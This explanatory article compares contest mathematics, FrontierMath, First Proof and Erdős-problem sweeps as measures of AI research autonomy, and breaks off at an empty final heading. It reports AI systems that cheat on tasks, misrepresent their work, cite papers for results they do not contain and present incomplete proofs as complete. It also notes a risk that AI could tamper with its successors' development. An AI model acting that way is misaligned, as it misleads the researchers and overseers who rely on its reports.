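# Contest Mathematics, Research Mathematics and the Measurement of AI Research Autonomy

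## What contest problems, research problems and research autonomy are

Research autonomy is how much of a research project an AI system does without human help, from choosing the question to checking the result. AI companies, governments and independent evaluators try to measure it, and some of the most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In July 2026, AI systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known contest for secondary-school students. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that dates from 1859.

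AI systems also fail in ways that few people would predict from these successes. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems that an internal model had attempted, as Liu recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Most of the attempts seem to have led to nothing worth releasing. Two months earlier another OpenAI model had settled ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Yet Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the company's agents complete only 46% of the everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and fail 75% of the tasks that involve writing code to run finished models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions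 debugging tasks that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at and that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. A contest medal is some evidence of a future researcher because these abilities tend to occur together in people, but AI systems have some of them without the others.

The puzzle matters most when the research is on AI itself. "Automated AI research" here means AI systems doing AI research and development with little or no human labour. Each generation of systems could then help build a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces this idea to I. J. Good, who called it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Chan and colleagues see several dangers in such a loop. AI abilities could grow faster than society can adapt. People who no longer do the research would lose the chance, and eventually the skill, to notice faults, including AI systems tampering with the development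 of their successors. A state or company with a sudden lead could also escape the checks that rivals and institutions now place on it. The loop might instead stall because computing hardware is scarce or some research tasks are hard to automate. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has good data on which tasks those are, and tests of research autonomy are one way to find out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how much AI is already speeding up the work at that company.

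### The stages of a research project

A research project has roughly six stages. Someone chooses a question, states it precisely, finds an approach, carries it out, checks the result and judges its value. Suppose an engineer suspects that a language model fails to use information from the early pages of long documents. She has to decide how to measure the problem, think of a change to the training that might reduce it, write the code and run the training, check that any improvement in the score isn't due to luck or a bug, and decide whether the gain justifies the cost. In mathematics, the stages are a conjecture, an exact statement, an idea for a proof, the written proof, refereeing, and other mathematicians' gradual judgment of the result's value.

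Real projects return to earlier stages. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the work as a cycle of discovery, proof and refutation, and a failed proof often sends a mathematician back to change the conjecture. The early stages can also be the larger part of the work. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI on research mathematics, gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a dynamics to describe how such objects change.

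| Stage | Does a contest problem test it? | Does a stated open problem test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | No | No |
| Stating it precisely | No | No, unless the system must also write the formal statement |
| Finding a route | Yes, within a fixed syllabus | Yes, with no guarantee that a route exists |
| Carrying it out | Yes, over minutes or hours | Yes, over anything from hours to years |
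| Checking the result | In part: the examiners already have a solution | In part: the system decides when it is done, then referees or a program take over |
| Judging its worth | No | No |

Contests and stated open problems thus cover the same middle stages, but under very different conditions. An Olympiad entrant has four and a half hours for three problems and knows that each can be solved with school methods, so if she is stuck, she just hasn't found the solution yet. A mathematician stuck for two years on an open problem does not know whether the statement is false, true but beyond present methods, or, like the continuum hypothesis, impossible to prove or refute from the standard axioms of mathematics. Liu adds that a technique that solved one research problem often fails on the next, while contest techniques recur year after year. Liu also notes that published papers leave out most of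 the failed attempts from which people or machines might learn how research is done.

Neither kind of problem covers the first two stages of research or the last. Abouzaid and colleagues say that their own test covers only the "most well-specified" stage. Companies make the same distinction when they describe their systems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction". Such a system may work alone for days and still have little autonomy over the project as a whole, because people choose and define the tasks.

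### Task length, ill-definedness and self-verification

Three properties help to compare tests that otherwise have little in common.

Task length is the time a skilled person would need for a task. FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that take specialists hours to days. In an example from AI research, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with AI help had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. The eight hours were a time limit, not the time needed to finish, since such a script can nearly always be made a little faster. Length is also a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a machine. METR (2026) estimated time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, and found them 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen than for software.

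Ill-definedness is the degree to which a task leaves open what the solver should do or what counts as success. Two of the ten questions in *First Proof* illustrate the range. One is whether an inequality holds for every pair of polynomials of a certain kind, so the answer is yes or no, with a proof. Another requires the solver to define a certain way of sorting mathematical objects into layers, then to "state and prove a characterization" of one of its features. The question specifies the terms to use in the theorem, but the solver has to write both the definition and the theorem. In AI research, speeding up a script is at the well-defined end of the range. Designing new tests of AI is at the other end, because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes such a test useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)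 describes a task in which models had to design such tests for METR's researchers to assess.

Self-verification is a system's ability to tell whether its own result is right. It differs from a verifier, which is a program that checks proposed solutions automatically and is part of the task rather than the system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system built on Claude, declined to submit answers to five of the ten problems in the third round of First Proof. A blank scored zero and a bad answer could score as low as minus one, so leaving a problem blank was sensible when the system had low confidence in its answer. Two of the five answers it submitted still scored below the mark for a correct solution. In AI research, the counterpart is the engineer's fifth step, in which an agent that has raised a model's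 score must work out whether the model improved or test questions leaked into the training data. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which makes an agent's own report of success weak evidence.

The three properties vary independently, and the search for Hadamard matrices shows how much they can differ within one problem. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their columns. From 2005, the smallest size for which nobody had found one was 668 rows. In August 2026, three people working with Claude announced a matrix of that size, along with matrices for all eleven other missing sizes below 2,000. The problem had been open for decades, yet it can be stated in a sentence, and an ordinary computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in seconds. The solver did not need to be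 good at checking its own work, because a short program could reject every wrong table.

METR's script task is likewise long, precise and quick to check, since it can be checked with a clock. Other tasks combine these properties differently. A researcher may take ten minutes to decide which of two experiments should get next week's computing time, but her team may need months to learn whether she chose well, or may never find out. A hundred-page proof in ordinary prose may answer an exact question and still take referees a year to check.

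### Hard, open and vague

"Hard", "open" and "vague" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A hard problem is one that capable solvers seldom solve. An open problem is one that nobody is known to have solved when the test begins. Its opposite is a known-answer problem, for which the people setting the test already have a solution. A vague problem is an ill-defined one.

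When AI systems began to work through the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, it became clear that open problems are not always hard. Liu recounts that Number 397 on the standard list was thought to be open until it turned out to be a problem from a 2012 test that China used to select its Olympiad team. It had been labelled open only because the people keeping the list had not come across the solution. Number 728 was open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods. The *First Proof* questions, by contrast, were known-answer problems that were still hard for public chatbots, which answered only two of the ten in trials before the release, according to Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026). Most of the questions were lemmas, small theorems used to prove a larger one, and their contributors had proofs of about five pages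 or less.

How vague a problem is doesn't depend on how hard it is or whether it is open. The Riemann hypothesis was a very hard open problem, but its statement was always clear. Tidying a folder of old code is a vague task that most programmers can do. So if a system proves a famous conjecture, that is strong evidence that it can find and carry out a difficult argument, but weak evidence about how it would handle a poorly defined task. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, makes a related point by treating benchmark scores and claims to have solved open problems as different achievements rather than successive levels on one scale of ability.

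### How Lean checks a proof, and what it leaves unchecked

Many of the recent mathematical results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a computer can check every step. The writer first states the theorem in code, along with any definitions it needs. The proof is then usually a series of short commands called tactics, such as "rewrite this side using that equation" or "argue by induction", and each command changes what is left to prove. Lean turns the commands into a complete record of elementary logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks that record and rejects it if any step breaks the rules.

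Only the kernel and the logic behind it need to be trustworthy. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, consider this a natural fit with AI. A language model can guess freely because the kernel rejects wrong guesses.

A writer can still mislead readers by adding a convenient axiom or by filling a gap with the word "sorry", which tells Lean to assume the missing piece. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends a command that lists every assumption behind a theorem; a normal proof rests on at most three standard ones. For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the manual recommends a stricter check, in which someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate file. A tool then confirms that the submitted proof has exactly that statement, uses only the permitted axioms and passes several independently written kernels.

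None of this shows that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem written with ordinary subtraction in mind can be true for that reason alone. Such mistakes are much harder to see in long definitions. In September 2026 OpenAI released a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Critics disputed, among other things, whether the formal statement matched the informal one, which they could do without finding a faulty step in the proof.

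The kernel also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. In July 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, in three or more dimensions. Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed the counterexample within a day, but specialists care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, says that other mathematicians must still understand a correct proof, build on it and eventually work it into the textbooks. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) would call a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even after a computer has checked it.

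## Contest scores and other tests with known answers

Most mathematical tests of AI use problems with known answers, ranging from school exercises to problems that would take a specialist days. Examiners can give every system the same problems, check its work against their own solutions, and count the failures as well as the successes. They don't have to decide whether a result is new or important.

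### How the Olympiad works

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959 and is open to students under 20. Every contestant gets the same six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Contestants write a proof for each problem, which human markers score out of seven, so a perfect total is 42. The 2026 contest in Shanghai had 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). A gold medal required at least 29 points, and seven students scored 42.

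Marking a proof takes judgment even when the marker knows a solution. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that the markers, called coordinators, work from confidential marking schemes, take input from the team leaders and consult one another to keep the marks consistent.

The contest format guarantees that school methods are enough and implies that each solution is short enough for a teenager to find and write down in about 90 minutes. An approach that needs university-level theory or forty pages of separate cases is therefore almost certainly the wrong one.

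### From 35 points to 42

In 2024 Google's systems solved four of the six IMO problems, a silver-medal score, after two to three days of computing (Himalaya Times, 2025). A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points within the students' time limit. IMO graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and the organisation's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score, according to Dawn (2025). OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs and announced the result itself. Dolinar added that the IMO could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. The coordinator also describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot, which is very different from the normal procedure.

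The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has only six problems, and in 2025 they happened to leave a wide gap in difficulty. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds and runs AI benchmarks, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that the AI systems solved, and 50, a level he calls "brutal", to the one they failed. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest. Because no IMO problem was rated between 25 and 50, it was impossible to tell from the score whether the new models had gone beyond 30. Epoch AI thought the real gain was in reliability, since each system produced five proofs without a logical gap even though it could submit only one answer per problem.

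In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote announced perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Huawei's system Celia and dots-note-3.0, a model from the social network RedNote, each scored 42, according to Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026). The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to return their answers by a deadline. RedNote said no language model had previously earned a perfect score under the IMO's official judging process. Its model is the lightest of three in its family, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

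The chip company NVIDIA scored lower but published a detailed account of its official entry. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report 30 points, with full marks on four problems and one point each on the third and sixth. For each problem, three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model first wrote 384 attempted proofs. Two of the versions then judged every attempt eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were favourable. If no proof passed, the models revised the best candidates using the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds. The run took 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to one specialised chip working for 200 days, and generated about 2.3 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce.

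Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, had objected to this kind of comparison a year earlier in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She likened it to letting several students work separately and then submit only the best of their solutions. She is right that this is unfair to the students, but the number of attempts matters less in research, as long as somebody can recognise the correct proof. NVIDIA's model judges put the total at about 32 points because they gave too much credit to the proofs on the two unsolved problems. A separate panel of models, which the team consulted after the contest, also scored those proofs too highly.

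More time did not help NVIDIA's system much either. Its four correct proofs passed the final checks within 76 minutes, and the search found nothing better before the deadline. The team let it continue, and after almost eight and a half hours it produced a better solution to the sixth problem but not to the third. Independent mathematicians gave the new solution four points out of seven.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports unofficial tests of five models on the 2026 problems. All five had finished training before the problems came out. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, both in its provider's coding agent and in AutoFyn, a program that manages a model's work on long tasks. The weaker models failed the third problem in all 18 of their runs. A second AI model checked each proof and three past medallists reviewed those checks, which is a weaker guarantee than official marking. Scores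 also depended on the software around the model. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its provider's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which moved it up a medal class.

Reported prices can also mislead. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), from the coding software company Cline, explains that the testers ran every model several times, kept its best score on each problem and gave the price of its single best run. A user who doesn't know in advance which run will succeed should therefore expect to pay more than twelve cents for a gold-medal score.

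### The task-length ladder

When OpenAI announced its 2025 score, its researcher Alexander Wei presented the result as the latest step in a progression toward problems that take longer to solve. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reproduces the estimates of how long top human solvers take per problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of grade-school exercises; one minute for MATH, a harder set; ten minutes for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest; and 100 minutes for the IMO. In an interview for Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei suggested that these times would keep growing as AI improved.

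Each rung of the ladder represents ten times as much time as the one below. Two rungs above the Olympiad would be 10,000 minutes, or about a month of full-time work, and four rungs above it would be a million minutes, or more than eight years. Riehl says a problem at the frontier of mathematics can take nine years, so on this reasoning, getting from the Olympiad to research takes four more steps of the same kind.

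The times for the upper rungs are rough, because Wei divided the length of an exam by the number of problems, and a time limit doesn't measure how long people need. The order of difficulty for people also differs from the order for models. The easiest problem of the 2025 Olympiad, by Evan Chen's ratings, depends on one observation about the sides of a triangle. No publicly available model solved it in tests by MathArena, a platform that evaluates language models on mathematics. The experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved it, but they needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence.

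The bigger weakness is that exercises differ from research problems in more than length. Some of the other differences do change as the tests get harder. GSM8K and AIME problems have a numerical answer, while an IMO marker has to read a proof. Sheryl Hsu, one of Wei's colleagues, saw this as progress towards real work, where results are often harder to check. But at every level, somebody has already solved the problem and chosen it because a contestant could solve it too. An unsolved problem doesn't come with an estimate of its length, since nobody has finished it. The nine years are known only afterwards, and they may include years spent on failed approaches.

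The ladder does support a narrower prediction, that AI systems would soon solve known-answer problems that take people hours or days.

### FrontierMath: hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath tests the prediction with problems of that length. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes 338 original problems, all but twelve of them secret. The 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 43 in Tier 4 are at research level.

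A system can run Python code while it works, and it finishes by submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. An automatic check then awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. The system can use up to a million tokens per problem, but once it has used 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message.

Problems in this design can be difficult without being open. A problem may require theory that only a few specialists know, but its author already has an answer and has shaped the question so that a program can check it. The scoring also doesn't penalize errors that would matter in research. A system gets full credit for the right number even if its reasoning is wrong, and it loses nothing by guessing because a blank and a mistake both score zero.

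The scores rose quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4 in October 2025. By September 2026 models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, who had predicted 32% for the end of that year. On Tier 4 alone, LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) lists Epoch AI's results of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in late August and 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September.

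Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and in June Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of them. GPT-5 Pro's score on Tier 4 rose from 13% to 19.5% on the repaired version. Stronger models had more to gain, because a perfect solver can match only about two-thirds of the answers if a third are wrong. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old Tiers 1 to 3, which would be about three-quarters of the sound problems.

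The errors also cast doubt on an earlier forecast. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, from October 2025, describes ten problems that GPT-5 failed to solve in 132 attempts each. The estimated ceiling of 70% is close to the share of problems that the later review did not flag, so it may have reflected mistakes in the answers as well as the limits of the models.

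Leaked answers could also explain the high scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of the problems, including 28 of the 48 in the earlier version of Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. On Tier 4, however, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 95%, and its developer, Anthropic, has no such access.

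GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 but only 3% of the 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which were selected partly for their difficulty. The two tests differ in more than whether the answers are known, but the model's near-perfect score on research-level questions with known answers clearly did not predict its score on open ones.

### Saturation and leaked answers

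A test becomes saturated when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This has now happened with tasks of three different lengths.

| Test | Time for a skilled person, per problem | What the system submits | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | About 10 minutes | A whole number | 100% (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) |
| IMO 2026 | About 90 to 100 minutes | A written proof | 42 of 42 (Huawei and RedNote) |
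| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Hours to days | An answer that a program can check | 100% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |

The AIME scores come from results that MathArena had published by 18 September 2026. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) compares them with the same two models' scores on research-level proofs in theoretical computer science. On questions drawn from recent mathematics papers, where only the final answer counts, GPT-5.5 scored 84% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70%. On the computer science proofs they scored 18.1% and 4.5%, even with five runs and ten rounds of discussion between a prover and a verifier in each run. Both models' scores fell much more between the paper questions and the proofs than between AIME and the paper questions. However, the subjects and scoring methods also differ, so the larger drop does not isolate the effect of requiring a proof.

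Leaked answers are a separate problem from saturation, though the two can look alike. Contest problems and their solutions soon appear online, and a model trained on them may recall a solution instead of working it out. *Soohak* (2026) notes that researchers have documented such contamination in widely used sets of contest problems. New problems avoid it for a while, which is one advantage of an annual contest. FrontierMath relies on secrecy instead, so Epoch AI can let models search the web for mathematics papers with little risk that they will find the answers.

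Neither method stops a test from becoming too easy. *RIP classic reasoning benchmarks*, a May 2026 essay summarised in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, recommends that test designers give up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easily graded answers, and problems on which human experts still do better than AI. FrontierMath has longer tasks with easily graded answers, and it too reached its ceiling within a year of GPT-5 Pro scoring 13%.

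### What known-answer tests can measure

Known-answer tests are best used for controlled comparisons. Researchers can keep the problems fixed and change one thing, as in the AutoFyn runs, where the same model scored 11.3 points higher with different software. They can also compare models across fields. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single scale of model ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest mathematics score on record, 170, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

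Tests with known answers also give an accurate success rate if the testers report every run. The testers choose all the problems before the system starts, so every failure counts toward the total. When a company announces that its system has solved a conjecture, readers can't work out a success rate unless the company also publishes the full list of problems it gave the system.

These tests leave out the choice of question, and they also seldom require a system to decide whether to give up. NVIDIA's team could let the search on the sixth Olympiad problem run past the deadline, knowing that a solution existed. On an open problem, the sensible course after eight hours could be to look for a counterexample, prove a weaker statement or drop the problem, and a score out of 42 is little evidence of how well a system makes that decision.

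Test designers can remove part of this guarantee. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test now included in MathArena that consists of plausible but false statements based on recent papers. The system has to notice that the statements are false. This is closer to a researcher's position, although somebody else still supplies each statement and already knows whether it is true.

Defenders of contest scores can reply that contest gains came before research gains. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, and Moshkov and colleagues credit Aletheia, a later research agent built on it, with moving the frontier from Olympiads to research-level mathematics. Aletheia generates, checks and revises proofs in a loop, much as NVIDIA's contest system does. AI use then became more widespread. Epoch AI found that only 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged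 using AI in April 2026, but by August a quarter did, and 6% said that AI had contributed substantially to the research.

The reply also weakens a popular argument from human experience. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, whom Riehl quotes, recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". But an 18-year-old medallist mainly lacks years of reading, whereas a language model has already trained on a large part of the mathematical literature. Contest-level skill may therefore take a model further into research than it would take a student.

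That makes contest results a reasonable early sign that a system will be able to write long, correct arguments about research mathematics. They don't predict well when it will do so, because the stages overlapped. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems before it reported the 98% score on Tier 4. Contest results are even less useful for predicting ability in other fields. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their general ability would suggest. The software pattern had held across most generations. Ranking models by their mathematics scores would therefore have underrated Claude at writing code, which is a large part of AI research.

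## Research proofs judged by experts, and whether a system knows it is right

FrontierMath gives full credit for a correct number, whatever reasoning led to it. First Proof, a series of tests by academic mathematicians, requires the AI system to write a complete proof. The problems come from unpublished research by the contributors, who have kept their proofs off the internet, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

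These are known-answer problems, but graders can't assess a submission just by comparing it with the contributor's proof, because a correct proof may take a completely different route and a wrong one may follow the same route and fail at a single step. Experts therefore have to read every submission. Before submitting, the system has to judge for itself whether its proof is finished.

### The February round

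The organisers published ten problems on 5 February 2026 and the solutions eight days later. Anyone could take part, and nobody enforced rules about human help or graded the answers. The companies' own systems solved more problems than the public chatbots, which had solved two in the organisers' trials. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI described an internal model's solutions to six problems as "highly likely" to be correct. Readers soon found a flaw in one, but experts seem to accept the other five. According to most of the experts its developers consulted, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved six.

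It is unclear how much of this the systems did alone. OpenAI acknowledged that people had picked the best of a few attempts on some problems, and that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as they came out. Some solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, and in some cases the organisers couldn't tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI.

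### The June round

For the next round, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited referees. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level problems, answers absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors first tried their problems on several public models, none of which solved any of the ten that the organisers eventually chose. Four systems then had up to 24 hours for the whole set, with no human input. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three came from academic teams and were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a proof.

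Two or three of the 30 referees read each of the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written it. The editors then chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. An error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could correct it without the correction needing review.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing submission, meaning one that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. Jiang and colleagues point out that the seven combine the successes of four systems, so no single system scored 70%. The totals below count the verdicts on individual submissions.

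| System | Submitted | Passed | Failed | Failed, but clearly said to be incomplete | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | $117 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 | $1,014 |

Technical faults cost ProofCouncil its tenth submission and corrupted parts of the Momus run.

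The contributors' estimates of how long the problems took them did not reliably predict how the systems would perform. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy worked seriously for four to five months on the research behind the sixth problem, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth needed about two weeks, at a third of his working time, for the fourth problem, but no system made substantial progress on it. Resemblance to published work mattered more. The second problem was a variant of a conjecture that took Richard Schwartz about four years, on and off, to prove. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof to the new setting, and some submissions reused his terminology and labels without crediting him.

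The referees also noticed that in failed proofs, systems often worked through routine steps in great detail but hurried past the hardest one, appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that doesn't contain the result. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's own papers for a theorem that isn't in it and that was essentially equivalent to what the system had to prove.

Errors of this kind can be hard to see. The fifth problem concerned an equation with random noise. ProofCouncil, which mainly uses GPT-5.5 Pro, solved it by a new route and proved a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, without the harness, also claimed a complete proof, but its argument cited a theorem as if the result held everywhere, when it holds only outside an exceptional set of probability zero. The submission described this step as the key point, and the editors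 thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the mistake.

According to the editors' summaries, only four of the 22 failing submissions clearly stated that the proof was incomplete. A fifth was labelled partial at the start but then continued as if it were complete. The editors did not systematically count such statements, so the true number may be higher. The conditions also discouraged systems from admitting that a proof was incomplete, because a blank page scored no higher than a wrong proof, and OpenAI instructed ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in its prompt not to return "until a complete proof is achieved".

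### How Aletheia works

Aletheia's developers tried to improve self-verification by making checking a separate job. The agent runs on Gemini Deep Think and works in ordinary mathematical prose:

1. A component called the Generator writes a candidate proof, using web search to find relevant papers.
2. A component called the Verifier reads the candidate and looks for errors. Unlike Lean, it is a language model and can be wrong.
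3. If the Verifier objects, a Reviser changes the proof, and the Verifier reads the new version.
4. The loop ends when the Verifier approves a proof or the attempts reach a preset limit. In the latter case Aletheia gives no solution.

Feng and colleagues separated the steps because they noticed that the model could find flaws in a finished proof that it had missed while writing it. They suggest this may be because training rewards a model for guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes its own wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

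The separation helped, though more on contest problems than on advanced ones. Aletheia answered 29 of 30 Olympiad-level problems and scored 96% on those. It declined many PhD-level exercises that it couldn't solve, answering fewer than 60% of the set, but only a little over 82% of the answers that passed its own check were correct. The model also invented papers to cite when it had no web search. After it was given search and trained to use it, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes credited them with results they don't contain.

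The February First Proof problems gave Aletheia a harder test. Its developers ran it once on each of two versions of Gemini, and both runs offered proofs of the same six problems and none for the other four. The expert verdicts in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) come to four correct proofs in one run and five in the other. The score of six counts the better proof of each problem, which the developers chose using their own expertise. Even then, two of the seven experts who read the chosen proof of the eighth problem considered it incomplete. None of the seven found an error in it, but they disagreed about how much detail a proof needs.

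An invalid proof of the seventh problem got past several checks. It assumed that a quantity called the Euler characteristic must be even, which doesn't follow unless certain finiteness conditions hold. Aletheia's Verifier approved the proof. A final review by Gemini then rated it "fixable" and produced a revised version, but the revision still relied on the assumption that made the proof invalid. The same review did reject a proof of the third problem.

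*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a 2026 paper on AI proof checking, later used the flawed proof as a test case. The paper explains that GPT-5.4 had difficulty constructing a precise disproof of the false step. The researchers therefore removed a second argument that depended on the first, and spelled out an assumption that specialists take for granted. Without these changes, the checker was likely to object to the second argument or the unstated assumption and miss the real error.

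### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Every problem in a First Proof test is known to have a solution. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on problems without that guarantee, all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open in the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online database. Aletheia returned answers to 212 of them. Mathematicians graded these answers, with the following results.

| Verdict on Aletheia's answer | Number |
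|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct only for a misread question | 50 |
| Right as intended, but already in the literature | 9 |
| Right as intended, and apparently new | 4 |
| Too ambiguous to mark | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could mark, 13 (6.5%) were correct for the problem as intended. Aletheia found existing solutions in the literature for five of the nine known results. It proved the other four itself, and people later found earlier proofs. Two of the four new results settled only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and they place them on the two lowest levels of their own novelty scale.

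For the 50 misread questions, the arguments were valid but answered something Erdős had not meant to ask, often something trivial. Even a short mathematical statement can be somewhat ill-defined, and Feng and colleagues observe that when a question leaves room for interpretation, the model tends to answer the easiest reading. Lean would not catch such a misreading either.

Aletheia's filter saved a great deal of reading by discarding 488 problems, but much remained. Aletheia ran for eight days, and the mathematicians then took until about 21 December just to narrow down the candidates. Specialists still had to examine the remaining candidates closely and search the literature for earlier solutions.

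Feng and colleagues later tested Deep Think, without Aletheia's separate checking, on the 13 problems where Aletheia had succeeded. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computing per problem. This supports Aletheia's design, but the comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems from its successes. The sweep also used an older Gemini model that was substantially weaker than the one available a month later.

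### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

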